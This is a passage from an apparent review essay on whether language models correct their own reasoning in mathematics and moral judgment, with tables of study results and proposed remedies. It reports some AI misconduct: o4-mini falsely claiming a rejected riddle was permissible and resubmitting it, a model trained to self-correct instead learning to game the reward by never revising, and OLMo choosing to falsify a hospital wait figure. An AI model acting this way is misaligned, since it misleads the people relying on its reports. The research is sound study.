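The table shows this for three of the eight models. AIME is a difficult American competition, Olympiad Bench is also hard, and Math500 is the easiest of the five sets.

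| Model | Problems | First candidate right (%) | Final answer right (%) | Net share of errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | AIME 2024 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 4% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 78.4 | 82.6 | 19% |
| | Math500 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 2% |
| | Olympiad Bench | 72.7 | 80.3 | 28% |
| | Math500 | 92.2 | 97.4 | 67% |
| gpt-oss-20b | AIME 2024 | 76.4 | 78.5 | 9% |
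| | Olympiad Bench | 67.7 | 73.5 | 18% |
| | Math500 | 90.9 | 93.9 | 33% |

Reflection removed between a third and two-thirds of these models' errors on Math500, the easiest problem set, but less than a tenth on AIME. The Math500 figures are rough because there were few errors to fix (DeepSeek-R1 went from 24 wrong answers to eight), and some of the apparent corrections may come from lines that the marking model misidentified as answers.

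Cutting reflection short gives a more direct measure of its value. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first candidate answer, it used 30% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection had therefore been preventing about a fifth of the errors the model would otherwise have made. That is a modest gain for the extra tokens, but it shows that some reflections do correct the first answer.

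The reason models keep so many wrong answers on difficult problems is less clear. A model may be biased toward its first answer, or it may be unable to solve the problem even when it reviews that answer impartially. Tsui's results with natural errors suggest that inability explains much of the failure, at least in small models. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to present the same wrong answers as another model's work and check whether the model rejects more of them.

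DeepSeek-R1 also returned to its answer more often on problems it was more likely to get right. It stated an average of 6.3 candidate answers per problem on Math500 and 3.7 on AIME 2024. But it reflected longer on the AIME problems, using about 3,450 tokens compared with 2,190 on Math500.

### Whether reasoning overturns a quick guess

The first candidate answer in these chains comes after long deliberation, so it is not a fast verdict. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 9,200 tokens on an average AIME 2024 problem before it stated any answer, and it could have discarded several ideas by then. *First Try Matters* therefore measures how well a model checks the result of its deliberation, and provides little evidence about whether deliberation can overturn a quick judgment.

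Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, obtained something closer to a fast verdict. They inserted a sentence into the model's private reasoning saying that it would answer without further thought, then made it answer. They did this 64 times for each question and took the most common answer. On AIME 2024, the three models solved 0% to 3% of the problems this way, and 63% to 77% after normal reasoning. On counting the letters in a word, DeepSeek-R1 went from 56% to 99%.

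If the reasoning had only defended the first guess, these scores would have stayed about the same. So on problems with checkable steps, reasoning models routinely reach the right answer when their quick guess is wrong. However, a smaller model gained only two percentage points on a set of logic puzzles. In normal use, the model never writes its guess down, so unlike the charity's slow stage, it has no stated verdict to defend.

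An unwritten guess still has some influence. Dang and colleagues split each set of questions in half by how far the guesses were from the reasoned answer, and chains were 21% to 43% longer in the half with the larger disagreement. On one AIME problem, DeepSeek-R1's guesses were around 20. Its reasoning reached the correct answer, 211, but it then used many more tokens reconsidering. Conflict seems to prompt deliberation, as in De Neys's account of people, but here it often made the model reconsider an answer that was already right.

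Dang and colleagues tested whether the guess was the cause by deleting the question as soon as the model first stated an answer. The text that followed became 31% to 53% shorter, while accuracy fell only slightly and sometimes rose. They think the model rereads the question, forms the same guess again and compares it with its result. But the model also needs the question to check its answer properly, so deleting it might shorten the text by itself. Their other experiment is more convincing on this point. A model reflected for longer when they trained wrong guesses into it, and less when they trained in correct ones.

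### Second attempts that repeat the first failure

Mathematics suits self-correction because a model can redo a calculation. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) instead tested self-correction on a task with many acceptable answers and a few strict rules. They asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to supply four trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem without copying any from the published tests. In half the sessions the models had to invent the questions, and in the other half they could look for existing riddles. Other language models judged the questions. The model being tested then had to explain why each rejected question had failed and try again.

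The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% after the models reflected and tried again. A second attempt would raise the share even without reflection. If each failed question had the same 23% chance of success on the next try, the total would reach 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.23 ≈ 41%. The same calculation gives 31% for invented questions, where the models reached 28%, and 49% for existing riddles, where they reached 60%. Reflection apparently helped when the models could search among known riddles, but had no measurable effect when they had to invent questions.

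When a second attempt failed, it repeated the first attempt's kind of failure 85.4% of the time. Weatherhead and colleagues would expect 74.7% by chance, given how common each kind was, so the meaningful figure is the excess of about 11 points. The language models used as judges agreed only moderately with human raters.

In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini came close to rationalization. It chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, acknowledging that the riddle was widely shared but falsely claiming that it wasn't in the tests the model had to avoid. After the judges rejected the question, the model justified the same choice and submitted the riddle again. It did so despite having outside feedback that its answer had failed, which intrinsic self-correction doesn't allow. The reasoning models in the study gained no more from reflection than the others did.

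### What has improved since 2023

Models have made the clearest progress in noticing their own mistakes. When Tsui ran the benchmark on reasoning models, the blind spot was small, and some of them corrected their own mistakes slightly more often than a user's. Qwen3-14B can run with or without a chain of thought. When a mistake was planted in its own answer, it reached the right answer 12% of the time without a chain of thought and 84% with one. Adding "Wait" raised its accuracy without a chain of thought to 87%, so the model already had the ability to correct itself but had not been using it.

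The improvement extends beyond mathematics, but its size varies by task. Training a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning reduced its blind spot from 86% to 2% on puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, but only from 47% to 23% on logical deduction.

Reasoning models often correct their own reasoning when a mistake is easy to verify, so the 2023 conclusion that models can't do this no longer holds in general. But on hard problems, most of the wrong answers they reach after long reasoning survive further reflection. The lily-pad example shows that a model can argue for a rejected answer twice.

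None of these experiments included models released in late 2026. Those models solve much harder problems, and training that rewards correct final answers should still favor catching mistakes along the way. But the corrections may be harder to count. Kang and colleagues could count them only because the models wrote down their candidate answers, and GPT-6 Astra needs to write out its reasoning for fewer tasks than earlier models did.

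## Moral verdicts of language models with and without deliberation

Unlike mathematics problems, most moral questions have no answer key, so studies of moral verdicts compare a model's responses under different conditions. They switch its reasoning on and off, or change whether it gives its verdict before or after its reasons.

### The same verdict for a different reason

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, from trolley problems to predictive policing. Each model answered every scenario three times in instant mode and three times in thinking mode. Each time, the model gave a yes-or-no verdict and chose the ethical framework behind it from six options, such as utilitarian or deontological (based on duties and rules). The table compares the majority answers in the two modes.

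| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Every model changed its framework more often than its verdict. DeepSeek changed its framework in 19 scenarios and its verdict in only eight, so in at least 11 scenarios it reached the same verdict for a different stated reason. This looks like rationalization, because a verdict that stays the same when its stated reason changes may never have depended on that reason.

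The results could also arise without rationalization, because different frameworks often support the same verdict. The duty to keep promises and the value of donors' future trust both count against spending the library money on housing, and a model could cite either one without rationalizing. A choice among six labels also leaves more room for change than a yes-or-no choice.

Some of the changes are probably due to chance. Even within one mode, a model's three answers named different frameworks in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode, and gave different verdicts in at most 7. With only three answers per mode, one unusual answer can change the majority.

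Claude's 33 tokens are only about two dozen words, so its verdicts may have been stable because it hardly deliberated. But Gemini used 16 times as many tokens and changed its verdict just as rarely. The thinking runs also started without the instant verdict in the text, so these models had no stated first verdict to defend.

Another result counts against rationalization. In instant mode, the five models disagreed about 21 scenarios. On those scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the 10 pairs of models agreed in instant mode, and 6.7 agreed with thinking. If each model had only defended its own quick verdict, agreement should have stayed about the same.

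However, Madur selected those 21 scenarios because the instant answers disagreed, and some disagreements that arise by chance will disappear when models answer again. In the other 79 scenarios, all five models had agreed at first, but four verdicts were no longer unanimous the second time. Agreement over all 100 scenarios barely changed. The increase on disputed cases is also no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons in the study.

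### Asking for the explanation first

When a model has no private chain of thought, its explanation can influence its verdict only if it writes the explanation first. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tried both orders on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The possible verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, both or neither was to blame, or that more information was needed.

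Asking for the explanation first changed 22.8% of the verdicts on 100 unaltered posts. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the verdict first and moved the instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions. The table shows how many verdicts each change altered. The first percentage column shows the share of posts on which three identical runs did not all produce the same verdict.

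| Model | Disagreement with itself | Explanation first | Instructions moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Both changes altered far more verdicts than repetition did, although the comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. The self-disagreement figures come from the full collection of 2,939 posts, where most verdicts blamed only the other party, and models rarely change verdicts of that kind. The 100 posts contained equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, as judged by GPT-4.1, so models would probably have disagreed with themselves more often on those posts.

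The last column is more relevant to deliberation. Moving the instructions gave the models no extra chance to reason, but it changed as many verdicts as asking for the explanation first. So the 22.8% can't be attributed to thinking before judging. It may mostly reflect the models' sensitivity to any change in the prompt. Explaining first did make the models slightly less likely to blame one side alone (67.2% of verdicts instead of 71.0%), which could reflect more balanced consideration.

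Reasoning models were not much steadier. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts across prompt formats. The fairest comparison is between a reasoning model and its ordinary version. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three structured formats 67.8% of the time without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. DeepSeek V3 did so 58.6% of the time, and R1, the reasoning model built on it, did so 61.3% of the time.

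### Re-checking in ambiguous cases

van Nuenen and Sachdeva also had a language model classify 9,831 chains of thought from three of the reasoning models. In 58.3% of the chains, the model had taken a side within the first third of its analysis, before giving balanced consideration to both parties. That is what a fast verdict followed by a defense would look like, but also what an easy case would look like.

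The classifier also looked for re-checking, such as reconsidering a first leaning or building the best case for the side the model was about to blame. The paper reports re-checking in 45.8% of chains in the main analysis but 85.6% in the appendix, and doesn't reconcile the two figures. In the appendix, only 28.4% of chains contained strong re-checking, meaning that it seemed capable of changing the verdict. The share was 50.0% for Claude and 14.0% for QwQ-32B, which often wrote "but wait" and went through the alternatives again without settling on one.

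The models tended to re-check the same dilemmas. If one model re-checked a case, the others did so 85.2% of the time. When a model re-checked a case in all three formats, its verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when it never re-checked. Ambiguous cases probably produce both the re-checking and the unstable verdicts, much as De Neys expects conflicting intuitions to start deliberation in people, so the re-checking need not have caused the instability. But it did not lead the models to a stable verdict.

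### Mature language and mismatched choices

A model may also give sophisticated reasons that have little to do with its choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) scored more than 600 answers from 13 models on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers but about 20% of typical human ones. Telling models to reason step by step did not significantly change the stage of their answers.

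Most models gave reasons that broadly matched their choices. Some, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to choose actions the researchers considered lower-stage but justify them with high-stage principles. The mismatch was smallest in large reasoning models. Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism", in which training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself.

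The evidence for mature language is stronger than the evidence for mismatched choices. Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and someone can argue for or against the same action at any stage. In his best-known dilemma, a man considers stealing a drug to save his wife, and someone could oppose the theft from fear of prison or from respect for a universal right to property. Assigning a stage to an action is therefore doubtful, whoever does it. Language models also did the scoring, and they may give higher scores to the same vocabulary that the tested models had learned.

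### Responsibility acknowledged and set aside

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) examined a choice with conflicting reasons. Two patients need the same kidney and differ only in that Patient B has a history of smoking, heavy drinking or drug use. In an earlier study, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A. Most of the language models in the 2026 study chose at random between the patients nearly every time.

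Seven of the models could answer with thinking on or off. In a related set of scenarios, thinking raised their ratings of Patient B's responsibility on a five-point scale by an average of 0.36 points for the illness and 0.56 points for losing the kidney. Yet they also chose randomly more often with thinking on (88.0% of the time) than with it off (81.5%). When models rated Patient B highly responsible but still chose randomly, they usually acknowledged the responsibility in their chains of thought and then set it aside, citing fairness or equal treatment.

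A rationalizer might do this, admitting a strong opposing consideration and then finding a reason to discount it. But the position is also coherent, since a doctor can believe both that smokers are responsible for their illness and that they have an equal claim to treatment. Hosseini and colleagues also see the position as coherent and call the preference a "stable normative commitment". Models also preferred to choose randomly when the allocation question came on its own, so they were not just trying to be consistent with earlier ratings.

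Five of the seven models gave Patient A the kidney at most 5% of the time with or without thinking, so thinking had little chance to change most of these verdicts. The clearest exception was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which favored Patient A in 32.8% of cases without thinking and 1.7% with it. Deliberation changed that model's verdicts rather than only defending its quick answers, though the change may not have been an improvement.

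### Deliberation that moves a choice toward a rule

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) provides better evidence that deliberation can change a moral choice. In one scenario, a hospital's average emergency-room wait is 38 minutes, and a state bonus that pays for three jobs requires a figure below 30. When asked what the hospital employee Dana should do, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, reasoned briefly and favored reporting the true figure. When told that it was Dana and must reply with a single letter, it chose to enter 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

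OLMo-3 acted against its own judgment in about a fifth of the scenarios used for this measure, but did so less often when it first reasoned about what was at stake. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same effect. Writing more before choosing can't explain the improvement, because Reblitz-Richardson compared the reasoning with a task of the same length unrelated to morality. Deliberation therefore moved these models away from a quick choice that they would have condemned in someone else.

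Deliberation moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B toward following a written approval rule even when doing so would harm an absent third party. As in Ng, Luke and Gawronski's experiments on people, deliberation may favor an explicit rule because it is easy to cite, even where the quick choice was better.

### Changing the wording without finding the fault

Moral self-correction usually means asking a model to revise a biased or offensive answer. These tasks have answer keys. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) used questions about people from different social groups that give too little information to answer. For example, a question might mention only two people's ages and then ask which of them is bad with technology. The right answer is always that one can't tell.

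Mistral-7B, a small model, gave that answer to 58.6% of the questions about age. The figure rose to 87.0% after five rounds with an instruction not to rely on stereotypes, and to 99.3% with a chain of thought added. But for four of six kinds of bias, the model was worse at identifying the stereotyped group with the self-correction text in its context than without it. On another task, it made many of its own replies less toxic but was less reliable at picking the less toxic of two replies.

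A model could score 100% on the stereotype questions by always answering that it can't tell. A slow stage that rejects every request the charity's director makes has the same weakness. To detect such a model, the test would need to include similar questions in which the text does say who is bad with technology.

In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe models that refuse an openly violent remark about immigrants but accept a suggestion to donate a boat so that the immigrants can go home. To correct this, the researchers trained small models to work out what a reply implies, its consequences and the moral value at stake before revising it. They report that this improved corrections across several tasks.

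Their training examples carry a risk, however, because they made them by giving another language model the correct moral judgment and asking it to explain why it was correct. This is close to what Evans and Wason asked of their participants, who justified wrong solutions as readily as right ones. The explanations may be sound when the supplied judgments are, but a model trained on them learns only from reasoning written to support a conclusion chosen in advance.

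### The missing answer key

Without an answer key, it is impossible to say how many first verdicts deliberation should have overturned. The earlier formula for final accuracy needs the share of first verdicts that are right (p) and the rates at which deliberation overturns right and wrong ones (a and b). A study of moral verdicts observes only the total share that changed:

share changed = pa + (1 − p)b

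Thinking changed 9% of Qwen's verdicts in Madur's study. On yes-or-no questions, each change either corrects an error or introduces one, so accuracy could have moved by anything from a nine-percentage-point gain to a nine-point loss. The 91% of verdicts that didn't change are just as hard to interpret without knowing which were right.

Many benchmarks count a verdict as correct if it matches what most human annotators said, but *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) points out that such labels show agreement among annotators, not moral truth. Agreement among models is even weaker evidence of moral truth, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published discussions of the standard dilemmas.

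Asking people to judge the reasoning instead of the verdict doesn't solve the problem either. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people looked for errors in models' moral reasoning. They reported more errors when the verdict contradicted the benchmark's label, even in reasoning that contained none. Their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had found an error.

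### What can be measured instead

A verdict that changes when nothing relevant has changed is a measurable sign of poor deliberation. When a change of format alters 22.8% of verdicts, at least 11.4% of all verdicts across the two formats must be wrong, because two incompatible verdicts on the same case can't both be right. The share could be higher, since verdicts that agree may also be wrong. This calculation assumes that no case is so close that two verdicts are equally acceptable.

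Deliberation should reduce this kind of inconsistency, and there is slight evidence that it can. Madur presented 10 dilemmas in three versions each, changing details such as a person's nationality or religion. DeepSeek's verdicts differed between versions in three dilemmas without thinking and in one with thinking. GPT-5.5 and Qwen each went from two to one. The sample is small, though, and each model improved by only one or two dilemmas.

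Deciding what is irrelevant can require a moral judgment. In one of the posts van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. The events were identical, but some people would say his attitude toward her matters.

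The opposite test changes a morally relevant fact. Hosseini and colleagues varied whether the patients could have known that the harmful behavior risked kidney failure. Models gave Patient A the kidney in 24.2% of cases when the patients had known, and 7.5% when they had no easy way to find out. Whether Patient B had smoked, drunk heavily or used drugs made almost no difference. Models without reasoning showed the same sensible pattern, so it doesn't show that deliberation was responsible. A more useful comparison would test whether thinking makes a model respond more to relevant facts and less to irrelevant ones.

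Neither test shows whether the slow stage depends on the first verdict. For that, researchers need the director's test of switching the first verdict, run on many cases:

D = (share judged permissible after "permissible") − (share judged permissible after "not permissible")

D is the gap between final verdicts described earlier, and measuring it requires no answer key. Suppose an advisory system calls 70% of requests permissible when its slow stage starts from "permissible", and 30% when it starts from "not permissible". D is then 0.4, where 1 would mean that the final verdict depends entirely on the starting one. Random variation makes D less precise but doesn't raise it on average, whereas it does increase a count of changed verdicts.

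None of these experiments on moral verdicts measured D. The closest evidence comes from work on other subjects, in which Mirtaheri and Belkin supplied models with answers and Esakkiraja and colleagues altered models' decisions about tools inside the network. Supplied answers had less influence when models could check their work. Models have little to check a moral verdict against, so D may well be higher for moral questions.

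## Ways to make the slow stage test the first verdict

If the director ran the charity's system from both starting verdicts and found a high D, its designers would have to change the slow stage. They could hide the first verdict from it, have it argue for the opposite verdict, or give the check to someone else. They could also give it outside information, train it to correct itself, or have it apply explicit principles by a separate method. Most of the evidence for these remedies comes from mathematics and factual questions.

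### Hiding the first verdict

A slow stage can't rationalize a verdict it hasn't seen. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method based on this idea. A model drafts an answer, writes questions that check the draft's claims, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises the draft. In one example, a model lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York City, but answers "Chicago" when asked separately where she was born.

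The researchers had the model Llama 65B write short biographies and scored the percentage of claims that an automatic fact-checker could support. The score rose from 55.9 without any checking to 60.8 when the model answered its checking questions with the draft in view, and to 63.7 when it answered each one separately without the draft. Adding a step that compared these independent answers with the draft raised it to 71.4. The comparison therefore helped more than hiding the draft. The biographies also shrank from an average of 16.6 claims to 12.3. By a rough calculation, unsupported claims fell from about seven per biography to between three and four, while supported claims fell by about 0.5 per biography.

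The model also did better with open questions than with yes-or-no questions, and the researchers saw examples of ChatGPT agreeing with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained. "What did the donor say about other uses?" is therefore a safer question than "Would the donor object?"

Later versions add other safeguards. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that answers the checking questions from retrieved documents and flags claims it can't verify. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes training a model to answer the original question again after checking and withhold its answer if the two attempts conflict. All of this work tests factual claims rather than moral verdicts.

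The method can fail because the draft still determines which questions the model generates. *Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a checker that judged all 42 test cases correctly but failed in use because the model it was checking gave it the wrong subproblems. If the slow stage generates its questions after the verdict "not permissible", they might cover the donor but not the families.

Hiding the verdict also doesn't remove the intuition behind it, since the same network may form the same guess again, as Dang and colleagues suspected reasoning models do. If the fast stage is usually right, hiding its verdict discards evidence. When Kumaran and colleagues hid Gemma's first answer and gave the model no advice, any change of answer came from chance or small differences in the prompt, so more frequent changes don't prove that a model is checking better.

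### Arguing for the opposite verdict

In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston returned to the experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two conflicting studies. They told some participants to be as objective as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. The instruction to be objective made little difference, but considering the opposite largely removed the bias.

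In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) tried similar instructions on language models using a classic puzzle. The solver learns that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule, proposes other triples, and is told whether each one fits. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" may keep testing triples like 8-10-12 and keep hearing "yes", when the rule is only that the numbers rise. Testing 1-2-3 would expose the mistake.

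One prompt was to reverse some property of the model's last triple, and another was to look for two rules at once, the hidden rule and its complement. Among the six models that wrote a chain of thought, the success rate rose from 42% to 56%, averaged over the two prompts. Among the five that did not, reversing a property raised the rate from 19% to 25%, but looking for two rules lowered it to 13%. So these prompts seem to help mainly when a model has room to deliberate.

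Considering the opposite can also limit how much confidence rises. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that models usually became 10 or 11 percentage points more confident over a debate. When prompted to consider why their opponent could win, they became only about three points more confident.

The effect of this on a moral verdict is harder to predict. In the number puzzle, every test gets a truthful answer, so an unusual test can prove a guess wrong. The charity's slow stage would get no such answer. It could write a fluent case for each verdict and then call the opposing case weak, or favor whichever case it wrote last. *SVSR* (2026) found that models that checked solutions by trying to refute them gave more balanced judgments than models that solved the problem again, but were less accurate overall.

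### Handing the check to another model or person

People and models tend to judge an answer more critically when they believe someone else gave it, so a checker that really is someone else might do better still. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 models on mathematics, logic and factual questions. They measured how much a checker could help if a model kept trying until the checker accepted a solution:

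gain = (share of accepted solutions that are right) − (share of all solutions that are right)

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 problems, and a checker accepts 90% of the right solutions and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 54 right solutions and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted solutions are right, a gain of 22 percentage points over the model alone. If it accepts 70% of the wrong solutions instead, the gain falls to 6 points.

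Models gained least from checking their own solutions and most when a model from a different family checked them, such as a Qwen model checking a Llama model. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or other models in their family. Checking helped most in mathematics and logic, and less with factual recall, where the checker needs the same knowledge as the solver. Moral verdicts may be more like recall in this respect.

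Models from different companies still share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both missed a question with four options, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors were random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

Adding checkers therefore helps less than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With an average correlation of 0.391 between the models' errors, the standard formula for the number of independent votes gives

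9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although nine independent judges of that quality would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a few of these errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models also share errors with a different kind of automated grader.

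Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a checker from another family may do little about this. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two checkers each accept 25% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 13% to 11%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each error rate to 15% reduces that share from 13% to 7%. The experiments used probes to read models' judgments of factual claims from their activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation by the same amount as in the example. The share of false claims that both accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with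 one kind of probe but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

These results are consistent with Lu and colleagues' if the main benefit of a checker from another family is that it avoids favoring solutions that resemble its own. Neither model had written the claims in Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, so there was no such bias to remove, and the remaining errors were ones the models shared. A second model could therefore reduce rationalization in the charity's system but still repeat a moral mistake that both models had learned from similar text.

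A human colleague may be a more independent checker, especially one who has information the system lacks. But any checker can persuade the system for the wrong reason. *CRAwDAD* (2025) found that models debating questions about cause and effect conceded more often when their opponent was more confident.

### Getting information from outside

External feedback is the most dependable remedy in fields that have it. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and no argument changes the result. External feedback can also supply very rare facts that deliberation can't, such as what one donor would accept in a flood. Checking its own claims made Llama 65B more accurate overall than a system that searched the web, but the search system still did better on very rare facts.

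In ethics, three sources could partly replace such tests. The first is the people affected, who know things no model can work out, such as whether the donor minds or how long the families can stay where they are. But they also have interests of their own, and a donor could refuse for a petty reason, so their answers inform the verdict without settling it.

Precedents show how other charities handled similar requests and what happened afterwards. They count as outside information only if the fast stage hasn't already learned from them. Explicit rules, such as the terms of the gift and charity law, can show that an option is forbidden but not that a permitted option is right, and someone has to interpret them.

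A model can also receive feedback and repeat its answer, as when o4-mini resubmitted its rejected lily-pad riddle. Or it may change too much. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an editing program that raised a score for agreement with sources by 12.9 points but preserved the text's original intent in only 16.0% of cases. A system that rewrote its advice to match the gift agreement might stop answering the director's question.

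### Training for correction

Tsui's experiment with the word "Wait" suggests that some models can correct mistakes but don't do so unprompted. Training could make them do so routinely. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried showing a Gemini model examples of wrong answers followed by right ones, then developed a method called SCoRe. The table gives percentages of all the mathematics problems in their test.

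| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Examples of corrections | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus right answers left alone | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The third row shows how such training can go wrong. The model learned to give a good first answer and never change it, which earns as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

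SCoRe discourages this in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus:

bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ is 1 if the first attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong, r₂ is the same for the second attempt, and α sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is α if the second attempt corrects a wrong answer, −α if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 if both attempts are right or both are wrong.

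SCoRe moved the model well past the break-even point for deliberation. When 60% of first answers are right, a model breaks even if it corrects wrong answers at 1.5 times the rate at which it overturns right ones. The untrained model corrected 10% of its wrong answers and overturned 30% of its right ones. After SCoRe, these rates were 14.5% and 2.3%, a ratio of about 6. But most of the gain came from overturning fewer right answers, and about 85% of wrong answers still went uncorrected. SCoRe also worked on programming problems, where the second attempt raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.6%.

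*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes later methods that train models to catch wrong steps planted in correct solutions, or to alternate between solving and checking. Models have also improved at reviewing their answers on request. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that reviewing answers raised average scores on every benchmark tested, but on the two hardest, some models changed right answers to wrong ones at rates of up to 13.25%.

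All of these gains depend on knowing which answers are right during training. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) calls feedback on outcomes the active ingredient. In ethics, r₁ and r₂ would have to come from people's judgments, so the bonus would reward moving toward the annotators' view, whether or not that view is correct. Models may also learn what a correction looks like without learning to correct errors. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction*, found that moral self-correction relies on shortcuts in the wording of the training examples, and that these shortcuts interfere when a model is also taught to diagnose its errors.

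### Applying explicit principles by a separate method

Some hybrid designs make the slow stage a different kind of process from the fast one. It might run through a list of rules or calculate what each option would do for each person, instead of continuing a text that already contains a verdict. SOFAI's slow solver works like this, which may be one reason it could override the fast one, but its designers tested it on finding routes across a grid, not on moral questions. The closest moral test is a simulated negotiation by Levine and colleagues, who wrote the answer key themselves.

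A separate method prevents rationalization only in the part of the reasoning it controls. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. *Grading the Graders* points out that when a language model translates a problem into Lean, the program checks the proof but not whether the model stated the problem correctly. A moral rule has the same weakness. "Redirect a gift only to prevent serious harm" gives a definite result once someone has decided whether three weeks in a school gym is serious harm. If a model that has already seen "not permissible" makes that decision, it can rationalize when interpreting the rule, even though every later step is correct.

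The choice of principles matters just as much. A charity that ranks promises above emergencies will reach different verdicts from one that ranks them the other way, and the slow stage can't determine which ranking is right. If the designers publish their principles, donors and families can at least dispute them before a verdict goes against them. It would also help if someone who hasn't seen the first verdict decided how the principles apply to the facts. Even then, the system may follow a written rule too readily, as Reblitz-Richardson's models did when obeying an approval rule harmed someone who was absent.

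### When a challenge overturns a right answer

All six remedies put pressure on the first verdict, which can dislodge it even when it is right. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Are You Sure?* with their FlipFlop experiment. They asked ten models of the time to classify texts or answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 percentage points. The rate of changed answers varied with the wording, from 24% after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" to 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

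Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, but not by enough to raise accuracy. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. About 88% of its first answers were right, so those rates imply a loss of about 9 percentage points and a gain of at most 3.5, close to the net loss of 6.4 the researchers reported.

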